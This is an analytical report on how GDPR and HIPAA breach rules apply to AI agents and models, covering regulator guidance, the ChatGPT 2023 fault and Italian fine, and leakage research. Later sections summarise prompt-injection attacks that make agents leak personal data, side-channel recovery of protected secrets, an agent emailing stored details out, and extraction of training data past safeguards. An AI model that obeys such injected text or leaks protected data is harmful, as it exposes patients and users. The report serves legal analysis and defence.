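France's data protection authority (CNIL) and an advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) published a joint note on 20 July 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique*. The note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), goes further on separation than the Spanish guidance by recommending that every agent have its own isolated memory, with no automatic access to other agents' memories. It also suggests limiting the size of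 each memory and replacing old entries regularly.

In one of the French examples, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder he shares with an agent but cannot tell whether its contents remain in one of the agent's memories. A company responding to a breach has the same problem, because deleting the original record doesn't show that the exposure has ended. CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to see, for each task, which data the agent used, which other agents and services took part, and in what order. The clinic company could have answered most of its questions with such a record.

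Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) matters to many agent providers because it leads EU supervision of several global technology companies. On 4 December 2026, the DPC (2026) announced that several of these companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach, and had agreed not to. It considers such training a violation of the GDPR. It also pointed out that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know the agent exists. If that agent's memory leaked, those people would be among the victims, and the company might be able to notify them only by public announcement.

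The Irish statement covers only training. The DPC is still assessing other issues with agents alongside its European counterparts and expects more cases involving them, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

### What binds and what advises

A company can violate the GDPR, but it can't violate the AEPD's guidance. The documents differ in weight:

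| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| The GDPR and the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of it | Binding |
| An authority's decision against a company | Binding on that company, unless a court overturns it |
| AEPD guidance | Advice to controllers and processors |
| AP warning | Public warning about a type of software |
| ICO report | Early views, under UK law |
| CNIL and CIANum note | Exploratory |
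| DPC statement | Announces companies' commitments, without a formal decision |

The Dutch AP's warning addressed the use of a type of software in general. PPC Land calls it "formal", which could mislead, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority warn a controller or processor that its planned processing is likely to break the law. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* similarly says that the British report is not formal ICO guidance.

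Advice from the authority that will handle the case still has practical force. The clinic company would report its Madrid breach to the AEPD, whose staff could fairly ask why the agent had all three abilities in the Rule of 2. The company could answer that it had other safeguards, but it would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned. The Irish and French authorities do not have to follow the Spanish guidance.

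Guidance from the EDPB would carry more weight across the EU, because the national authorities adopt it together. According to its work programme, the EDPB (2026) is preparing guidelines on topics including anonymisation and pseudonymisation. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation in July, concern the collection of training data. That month, CNIL and CIANum suggested that the EDPB turn to agents next. They expected separate guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together by the end of 2026.

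### Data that moves between two memories

Suppose the clinic company also uses a recruitment agent to screen job applicants. One of its patients applies for a job, and the billing agent's note about her surgery ends up in the recruitment agent's memory without leaving the company.

The AEPD treats poorly separated memory as a threat from authorised processing. It mentions excessive processing and passing data to third parties involved in another activity, but doesn't call either a breach. This is weak evidence that it wouldn't consider them breaches, since it lists breaches elsewhere among the threats from authorised processing.

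The argument against calling this a breach is that the company held the note both before and after it was copied, and a program that copies text is not an unauthorised person. On this view, the company has used health data for the wrong purpose, which is unlawful but does not require notification. If every stray copy were a breach, companies with several agents would have to record many events in their breach registers that nobody had noticed.

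The opposing argument is that permission to see data varies within a company. A hospital clerk who looks up her neighbour's file has gained unauthorised access, even though the file never left the hospital. The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 count access by unauthorised recipients as a form of unauthorised processing, and do not require those recipients to be outsiders. A recruiter who reads about the applicant's surgery is also unauthorised, although she did nothing wrong.

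The most workable dividing line is whether the data reached someone who had no permission to see it, or whether the move altered or destroyed anything. No regulator named here has adopted that test, so these classifications are only probable:

| What happened to the note | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| It sat in the recruitment memory, and records show that nobody opened it | Unlawful processing, no breach |
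| A recruiter read it in the agent's reply | Confidentiality breach |
| The recruitment agent sent it to an outside screening firm | Confidentiality breach |
| It overwrote part of another person's record | Integrity breach |
| The agent used it to rank the applicant lower, and no person saw it | Unlawful processing, breach uncertain |

The last case fits the definition least well. No human learned about the surgery, yet the applicant may have lost a job because of it, which is worse than a recruiter glancing at the note and closing it. Rules on automated decisions and discrimination may protect her, but they don't require the company to tell her within days.

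The answer is more definite in Los Angeles, because HIPAA presumes a breach even when the impermissible use is inside the organisation. In Madrid, the company's safest course is to record the event in its breach register, with its reasons for notifying or not, and to check whether anyone opened the note.

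## What regulators and courts have decided about model outputs and memorised data

An agent can leak text from its context window, memory or logs, and its model can sometimes also reproduce training data from its weights, such as a phone number or a paragraph of text. Suppose the clinic company had fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on its 900 patient summaries, and the model then told one patient another's diagnosis. No data protection authority or court appears to have decided whether that would be a breach. The answer depends partly on whether the weights contained personal data, which European regulators disagree about.

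### The argument that models store no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in July 2024, argues that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR. It bases this on how a model handles text. Software cuts the text into tokens, usually smaller than words, and gives each one a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's weights to capture which tokens tend to follow which. On this account, the model has learned that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German and not information about a woman called Mia Müller.

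The legal argument relies on earlier rulings in which the EU Court of Justice treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The commissioner argues that neither a fragment such as "ller" nor a statistical link between two fragments does this. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

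Researchers have made models reproduce personal data from their training. The commissioner responds that, under another part of the case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. An attacker also needs the original training data to check whether the output is real or invented.

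This last point is weaker than it looks, because a blackmailer who obtains a plausible diagnosis may use it without checking. The clinic company could check easily, because it has the 900 summaries. People can also come across memorised data by accident.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection does not exempt outputs from data protection law. If a chatbot gives out information about a person, that person can ask the organisation running it for access, correction or erasure, at least for the inputs and outputs. The commissioner also advises organisations to add their own filters against extraction, but doubts that the extracted records would be personal data.

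### The EDPB's test

The EDPB took a different view five months later, after Ireland's authority asked it for an opinion. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (weights). Information encoded as numbers can still relate to a person if someone can extract it.

Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate her voice. For models with no such purpose, the EDPB wants authorities to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

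- that someone extracts her data directly from the model
- that someone obtains her data by querying it, whether deliberately or not

Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. "Anyone else" includes people who were never supposed to have the model. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public, but it should still consider what happens if outsiders obtain the internal model.

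The developer has to supply evidence that its measures worked. If its documents do not persuade the authority, the authority can find that the developer has failed to show compliance with the GDPR. The EDPB lists tests for several kinds of attack, including regurgitation (the model repeats training data) and membership inference (the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training set). Passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested.

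Neither document binds a court, but the EDPB's opinion carries more weight than the Hamburg paper. Germany's federal commissioner (BfDI) has since adopted the EDPB's premise that models may contain personal data, in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which closed in August 2025.

Lawyers had already criticised the Hamburg paper. Under the test in the law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a model holds personal data if someone is reasonably likely, in a given application, to use a prompt that leads to a person being identified. The same model could then hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts Hamburg's position with a stricter one, under which a provider must check a model for extractable personal data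 before deploying it.

### Stolen weights and leaked sentences

Ireland's questions to the EDPB did not concern breach notification, and the Hamburg paper does not discuss it. But the EDPB's reasoning and the Hamburg paper's lead to different results when applied to the definition of a breach in Article 4(12). The table assumes that the clinic's fine-tuned model would fail the EDPB's test, which is likely for a model trained on a small set of medical notes.

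| Event | On Hamburg's view | On the EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised a diagnosis, and nobody has obtained it | No breach | No breach, but the company needs a legal basis |
| A thief copies the weights | No breach | Breach, with notice depending on the risk |
| The model tells one patient another's real diagnosis | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| An outsider works out that a woman's record was in the training data | Unclear | Probably a breach, because it reveals that she is a patient |

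The two views differ most over theft. On Hamburg's view, the company has lost a valuable file but no personal data, whereas on the EDPB's view it has lost health data on up to 900 people and has to assess the risk to them.

The theft of a model that fails the anonymity test can still fall below Article 33's risk threshold. If a company's tests recovered only one harmless fragment in a million attempts, it might have to record the breach in its internal register but not report it. The clinic company could hardly argue this unless it had run such tests before the theft.

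Output filters would not help much if the weights were stolen, because they work outside the weights. They protect patients who use the chatbot, but a thief can query his own copy without them as often as he likes. The exemption for encrypted data doesn't fit either. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection points out that training is not encryption, because no key turns the weights back into the original texts.

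When a model shows a patient another person's diagnosis, the dispute over storage matters much less. KC and colleagues consider extracted text the easiest case to classify, because reproducing someone's data is disclosure. Under the broad reading of "breach of security", that disclosure is a breach even though the model worked as designed.

The company should first check whether the diagnosis was in the agent's context window. If it was, the agent leaked a retrieved record and the weights are irrelevant. If it wasn't, the company can search the 900 training summaries for a match. A match on a long or unusual passage would give the company the reasonable certainty that starts the 72-hour notification period, but a match on a common phrase like "high blood pressure" might be chance.

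### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

In the best-documented breach at an AI chatbot, on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, may also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, card type, last four card digits and expiry date. The breach did not involve the model's weights.

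Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, traced the fault to the software that queues users' prompts and returns the answers (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). Errors in a few lines of code duplicated some of this traffic and sent it to other users' queues. The fault lasted nine hours and affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in that time, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day and used its log files to work out whose data other users might have seen.

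A chat title summarises what someone typed, so it can be as revealing as a search query. The fault showed existing text to the wrong people, which makes it closer to the risks to an agent's context and memory than to memorisation. Neither OpenAI nor the Garante disputed that it was a personal data breach, although no attacker was involved.

OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March, within 72 hours. The next day it published an account of the fault and emailed everyone who might be affected. It did not notify the Garante. It was setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time and assumed that the Irish authority would pass the details to the others.

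This assumption relied on the GDPR's one-stop shop. A company with its main or only EU establishment in one country generally deals with that country's authority, which leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment on 20 March 2023 and founded its Irish subsidiary a few days later. The Garante concluded that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every EU country with affected users, and that it had therefore violated Article 33.

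The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 state the same rule for companies without an EU establishment, in wording adopted on 28 March 2023, eight days after the fault. A US start-up that sells an agent directly to Europeans might therefore have to file more than two dozen notices within 72 hours, while the clinic company, with its Madrid office, would normally file one.

OpenAI also maintained that the risk was low and that it had emailed users voluntarily. In its initial charges, the Garante had read those emails as an admission that the risk was high. In its final decision, the Garante called the violation minor, citing the small number of Italians affected, the ordinary nature of the data, the quick repair and the notice to Ireland. It did not explain in detail why the breach met Article 33's risk threshold.

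### The Italian fine and the judgment that annulled it

News of the fault prompted a much wider investigation. On 30 March 2023 the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and on 11 April it agreed to lift the ban on conditions, including a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. Many headlines linked the fine to the breach, but the failure to notify accounted for about 2% of it:

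| Violation found by the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training, poor information to the public, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| No agreed information campaign, as the Garante had ordered | €5,680,000 |
| No notice of the breach to the Garante | €320,000 |

The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million.

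On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante lost the power to decide the case when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier, but after the recognition it should have handed the file to Ireland.

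The Garante had tried to split the case. It sent Ireland the ongoing violations and kept those it considered complete, such as the missed notice, which it dated to 23 March 2023. The court found no legal basis for this split. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up a new establishment before a final decision. The court added that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the nature of each violation before deciding who had the power to examine it. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

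OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The Tribunale di Roma accepted the first and did not rule on the rest, including one about Article 33. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports the same conclusion from two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), considers the result a defeat on the merits in practice. That may be true of the fine but not of the legal question, because the judgment decides who could punish OpenAI in November 2024 and leaves open whom OpenAI had to notify in March 2023.

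The Garante's answer to that second question still looks right. The court accepted that the Garante could lawfully open proceedings before February 2024, which makes sense only if the one-stop shop did not yet apply. A company in OpenAI's position today would be unwise to notify only one authority.

Ireland could in principle take up the point, but it would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law by notifying only Ireland. It does not appear to have announced any finding on the fault. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante has removed the annulled decision from its website.

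### False statements about real people

A model can also output false information about a person. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about this. It filed the first with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about him more broadly.

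The second complaint went to Norway's authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. No decision on the merits of either complaint appears to have been published.

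Both complaints rely on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This provision fits the facts better than breach law does. A false murder conviction is personal data because it is information about an identifiable man, but the falsehood first existed in the model's output. OpenAI had not lost a secret record of a conviction, disclosed anything confidential or altered a correct record.

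The Garante classified false outputs in the same way. It charged OpenAI with inaccuracy separately from the breach. In its final decision, it treated the inaccuracy as a continuing violation and referred it to Ireland without deciding it. The Garante drew on the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which accepted in 2024 that OpenAI trains its models for purposes other than giving accurate information, but added that users are likely to believe the answers. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes therefore helps with transparency but does not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

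OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects false statements about a person through further training where possible and otherwise blocks that person's details from outputs. It also argued that no language model can be completely accurate. If regulators accept this argument, their dispute with OpenAI will be about which measures are reasonable, since Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data.

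Courts have so far dealt with false outputs mainly under defamation law and similar rules. In May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT had said was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it. In September 2025 Hamburg's regional court issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. Neither court decided its case under data protection law, and the GDPR does not protect organisations such as Campact.

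An agent's false statement can become a breach because agents write to files and databases. If the clinic's agent invents a diagnosis in a reply, the company has an accuracy problem, but saving that diagnosis over the correct one is an integrity breach. Disclosing true details within a false story can also be a breach, as it could have been if ChatGPT had taken Holmen's family details from another user's private conversation.

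### Song lyrics and stock photographs

Copyright courts have gone further than data protection authorities in deciding what model weights contain. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests.

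The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the weights store them only as probabilities. EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the lyrics were too long and too distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the requests. The exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI because it allows copying for analysis, but not the lasting retention of whole works in a model. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

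A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled largely for Stability AI in a claim by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the United Kingdom. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, and that the model's weights had never contained one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

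The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability had trained it, but did not claim that the weights contained copies of its photographs. During the trial, it also dropped its claims over training and outputs. The London court therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a particular work, which was the central question in Munich.

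The Munich court's reasoning applies to personal data in two respects. Like the EDPB, the court rejected the idea that information disappears once training has turned it into probabilities. Its reasoning also weakens the Hamburg argument about disproportionate effort, because anyone can ask a chatbot for the words of a song. However, simple prompts that recover famous lyrics, which appear on thousands of web pages, may well fail to recover a patient's diagnosis that appears in only one document.

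Memorisation is also harder to prove for personal data than for copyrighted text, because a model can guess that a man called Hans lives in Munich but would not reproduce a whole verse by chance. But the GDPR protects personal facts in any wording, so a paraphrase that would avoid a copyright claim can still disclose someone's illness.

Memorisation would not be a breach even if the Munich court's reasoning applied in full to personal data. A copyright owner can object to an unauthorised copy simply because it exists, but a company whose model contains personal data has nothing to notify until someone takes the model or gets the data out of it.

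### Rulings on memorised personal data

As of early December 2026, no court in the EU or the United States appears to have ruled on whether a model causes a breach when it reproduces personal data from its weights. The closest European cases concern training. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an interim injunction to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

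American plaintiffs have had little more success. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of taking personal data from the internet to train its models. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in May 2024 because it was too long and unfocused to assess. Personal data has also come up in US copyright cases, but mostly as evidence, for example when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs.

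US breach laws would probably lead to different results from the GDPR. California's breach statute might not have required notice of the March 2023 fault, because the last four digits of a card are not a card number, but a chat title that mentioned an illness could count as medical information. Even after AB 1008, it is unclear whether that statute covers data in weights. HIPAA's definition of protected health information, however, covers data kept "in any other form or medium". If the clinic's fine-tuned model disclosed a Los Angeles patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the company would face HIPAA's presumption of a breach however a court classified the weights.

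| Output or event | How authorities and courts have treated it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault shows one user another's chat titles or payment details | As a breach | Whether OpenAI had to notify Italy, since the court annulled the fine without deciding |
| A model invents facts about a person | As possible inaccuracy under the GDPR, or defamation | What counts as a reasonable step to correct a model |
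| A model reproduces song lyrics from its weights | As copyright infringement, in Munich | Whether higher courts agree |
| A model reproduces confidential personal data from its weights | No ruling found | Whether it is a breach, which seems likely |
| A thief copies weights that hold extractable personal data | No ruling found | Whether the weights are personal data |
| A model reproduces personal data that was already public | No ruling found | Whether the disclosure is unauthorised |

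Public data is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose a model gives out a woman's phone number that its developer copied from her old website. The developer could argue that nobody lost control of the number, because she published it herself, and that any fault lies in the training. She could answer that she took the page down years ago and that the person who now has her number would never have found it. An authority would probably treat her case as a matter of erasure or the legal basis for training. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the number had only ever appeared in a leaked customer file.

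## What experiments show about leakage from context, memory and model weights

Researchers can measure how often agents and models disclose personal data, whether by accident or because someone extracts it, but whether a disclosure amounts to a breach is a legal question. In a typical experiment, they give an agent invented personal data and a task, decide in advance which details the task requires, and count how many other details the agent passes on. The leakage rate may be a share of tasks, details or attacks, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

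A leak in an experiment also differs from a legal breach. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts and argue that organisations cannot measure an agent's compliance without explicit limits on what it may do. They count discriminatory results and unsafe advice as breaches, which the GDPR's definition does not cover.

### Agents that share more than a task needs

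*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and the software platform GitLab. Each task came with a chat, email or note that included sensitive facts the task didn't require, and none of the tasks involved an attacker. In one, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code, and its comment also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence.

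Agents leaked such facts in 10% of tasks when they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in 46% when they ran on GPT-4o mini. Instructions with worked examples of what to leave out lowered the range to between 6% and 18%, but the agents then completed fewer tasks. Long free text was the main problem. At least one model leaked something in 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but only 1 of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The clinic's billing agent writes emails, so its work belongs with the riskier tasks.

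The researchers also asked the models directly whether sharing the sensitive facts would be acceptable. GPT-4o mini said no 89% of the time, yet withheld the facts in only 54% of tasks. An agent's answers to questions about privacy are therefore weak evidence that a company's security is adequate.

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (*PiSAs*, 2026) tested eight newer models on 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as planning a patient's discharge from hospital. Despite a strongly worded privacy instruction, a single agent with access to everything passed on 19% of the details it should have left out when it ran on GPT-6 Astra, 40% on Claude Fable 5.1 and 50% on Kimi K2.5.

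These figures probably overstate what would reach an outsider. The researchers counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs, and they checked the agent's working summary, not its final answer. They also report that single agents exposed 100% of restricted details to the wrong users, but this result follows from the design, in which all users share one agent.

In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten o'clock. This difference matters to a clinic because an invoice lists the reason for a patient's visit beside the date and the price.

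An agent that reads more personal data than it needs can create a legal problem even if none of the data leaks. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that every agent tested retrieved more than its task required. Under HIPAA, that may already be a presumed breach. Under the GDPR, it is more likely to be excessive processing than a breach, though an authority could fairly ask why the company let its agent open whole records after warnings in several studies.

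### Agents that follow hidden instructions

When an attacker is involved, the agent may send data to someone who wants to misuse it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a fictitious bank's agent using planted text. Most models did not leak passwords even when the attack otherwise worked, but they did leak other personal data. The clinic's patients would therefore still be at risk, because the data to protect includes their names, diagnoses and insurance numbers. The attacks worked best when the agent's real task was also to extract data, which is much of what a billing agent does.

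The largest set of attempts comes from a public competition. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The competition's scenarios include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments, so a successful attack is not always a leak.

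Newer models resist prompt injection better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These figures come from Anthropic's own system card for Opus 5.

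How well a model resists attack can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Attackers can try as often as they like against an agent that answers email from strangers, so a company needs to know the attack success rate for its own set-up over repeated attempts.

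*GapLeak* (2026) found that telling web agents to use no more information than they needed only partly reduced disclosure, because the agents could still reach the sensitive sources. The instructions also made the agents worse at their tasks. These findings support limits that the software enforces.

Success rates are relevant to whether the clinic company's security was adequate, but they provide little evidence of what happened on the Monday in question. The 2% success rate applies to attacks whose outcome is still unknown, and the company's log already shows that its agent contacted the attacker's server. The company therefore cannot use the 2% rate to argue that its agent probably leaked nothing.

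A "successful" attack in a study does not always mean that data left the system. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) counted an attack in one test as successful if the agent called a function that could send data, whether or not the connection would have let the data out. Some of those attacks may therefore have failed to connect, and a failed connection would not require notice in California.

### Secrets that leave without appearing in the text

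Most leak tests have a second model look for the secret in the output. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, show that this can miss leaks. They told eight commercial models to protect a random number, made harmless requests, and trained a separate program to guess the number from the replies. A model told to protect a value tends to avoid it, which leaves a statistical trace.

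With Claude Opus 4.6, the program recovered a four-digit number exactly in 82% of cases, compared with 0.01% by chance. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, never leaked numbers of four or more digits more often than chance would predict. In a separate test that did use prompt injection, the researchers recovered all nine digits of a social security number from a realistic assistant in about three quarters of trials with Opus 4.6, although the assistant had refused every direct request for the number.

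The method works only if the attacker has studied the model beforehand and knows how long the secret is, and if the operator's instructions name the value they protect. An attacker who can make an agent send its context in plain text does not need this method. If an investigator searches the transmitted text for insurance numbers and finds none, that is still good evidence that none left, unless the log also shows an outsider sending long series of odd but harmless messages.

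### What assistants remember after deletion

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested long-term memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 conversations on free accounts for two invented people. Each person had about 83 personal details, such as a home address, an illness or a falling-out with parents. The researchers mentioned these details in passing, without asking the assistant to remember them, and later tried to retrieve them.

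ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%. Asking specific questions revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page that users can view. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on that page. A company that used such a page to estimate the size of a breach would probably underestimate it. The business products that a clinic would buy may behave differently.

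The researchers then deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again:

| Assistant | Details disclosed after deletion, direct questions | Average over all deletion tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The first column covers ordinary chats. When the chats had included phrases such as "remember this", Copilot's figure for direct questions fell from 23.8% to 1.9%, although one would expect such phrases to make memories last longer. The test used only two invented people, so swings like this are a good reason not to rank the products. The researchers chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess, but this works better for an address than for a relationship status.

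In nearly all of these tests, the assistant gave the details to the account's own user, which is not an unauthorised disclosure. The results are better evidence about erasure, because they suggest that an intruder could obtain data a company thought it had deleted. A company should therefore be cautious about excluding former patients from its count of people affected just because someone used the delete function.

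Gemini was the exception because it could send email by itself. Under prompts designed to draw out stored details, it sent them to an outside recipient in 31.9% of cases, and it sent 59 of the 83 details at least once. At a clinic, such a disclosure would be a confidentiality breach. Jarin and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and the 31.9% figure does not estimate how often Gemini would disclose details in everyday use.

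### Memories that reach the wrong task or the wrong person

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often details stored for one purpose turn up in messages written for another. They created ten profiles with about 147 details each and had models write to recipients such as landlords, loan officers and emergency room staff. One message to a landlord about a lease disclosed the user's suspended nursing licence.

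When the models attempted every task five times, they leaked between 15% (GPT-4o) and 69% (Qwen-3 32B) of the details at least once. For GPT-5, the share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A detail counted only if the message stated it in full, so the figures exclude hints and partial disclosures.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the released *CIMemories* data for missing many labels and calls the results hard to reproduce. *CIMemories* deliberately leaves disputed cases out of the scoring, which may explain some of the missing labels. Even so, the benchmark is small and covers 2025 models.

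*HEAMS* (2026) is a larger study and includes a baseline without memory. Over 729 tasks, agents with no memory disclosed 1.2% of the details they should have withheld, which gives an idea of how much guesswork and scoring error contribute. With four memory systems, the rate was between 35% and 53%. A rule to retrieve memories only when necessary cut one system's rate from 35% to 17%, while its share of helpful answers fell only from 75% to 70%. A supervisory authority could reasonably ask a company why it had not adopted a safeguard that reduces helpfulness so little.

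Training can also reduce leakage. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it cut the share of details that a small model ever leaked on *CIMemories* from about 26% to under 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model share private memories more freely, so a standard model's published leakage rate may not hold for a version the clinic has customised.

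When several people share a system, memory can also expose data to colleagues. Gupta and colleagues gave each user an agent. When they added private and shared memory, the share of restricted details exposed to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. Many of these details were only stored where the wrong person's agent could read them. As with the surgery note in the recruitment agent's memory, storing them there is probably unlawful processing but not a breach until someone opens them.

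Counting details one by one can also understate what a thief learns. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues built 288 cases in which no single session reveals a sensitive fact but the sessions together do. For example, three routine billing notes might together show that a patient is having fertility treatment. Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), which used 300 profiles over 80 sessions, leakage eventually became higher with memory than without it because of what users said, even though they said less.

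Other researchers have attacked the memory store itself. The agents in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) kept every user's records together, and separating them would have limited what an attacker could reach. But *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through the agent's tools that worked even though records were separated by user. It extracted 80% of the records when the user could trigger it any number of times, and 47% when limited to 20 triggers. Separation can limit a breach to one patient, but that patient's notes are still exposed while the agent has them open.

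This kind of evidence might help patients most in a California damages claim. A patient could cite these studies to argue that a hijacked agent that could reach 600 summaries posed a significant risk, but the studies would not show that the agent opened her summary.

### Text extracted from model weights

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for memorisation. Researchers take a passage of 100 tokens that they know was in the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

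*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early work extracted hundreds of training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, using only a model's outputs. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), later studies found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage appears more often in training, and when the prompt includes more of the original. Another team recovered gigabytes of training data from various models and bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards.

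Researchers have recently gone from extracting short passages to reconstructing some copyrighted books almost completely from models whose weights anyone can download. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extended the tests to commercial products, where researchers have much less control over the model and must get past its safeguards.

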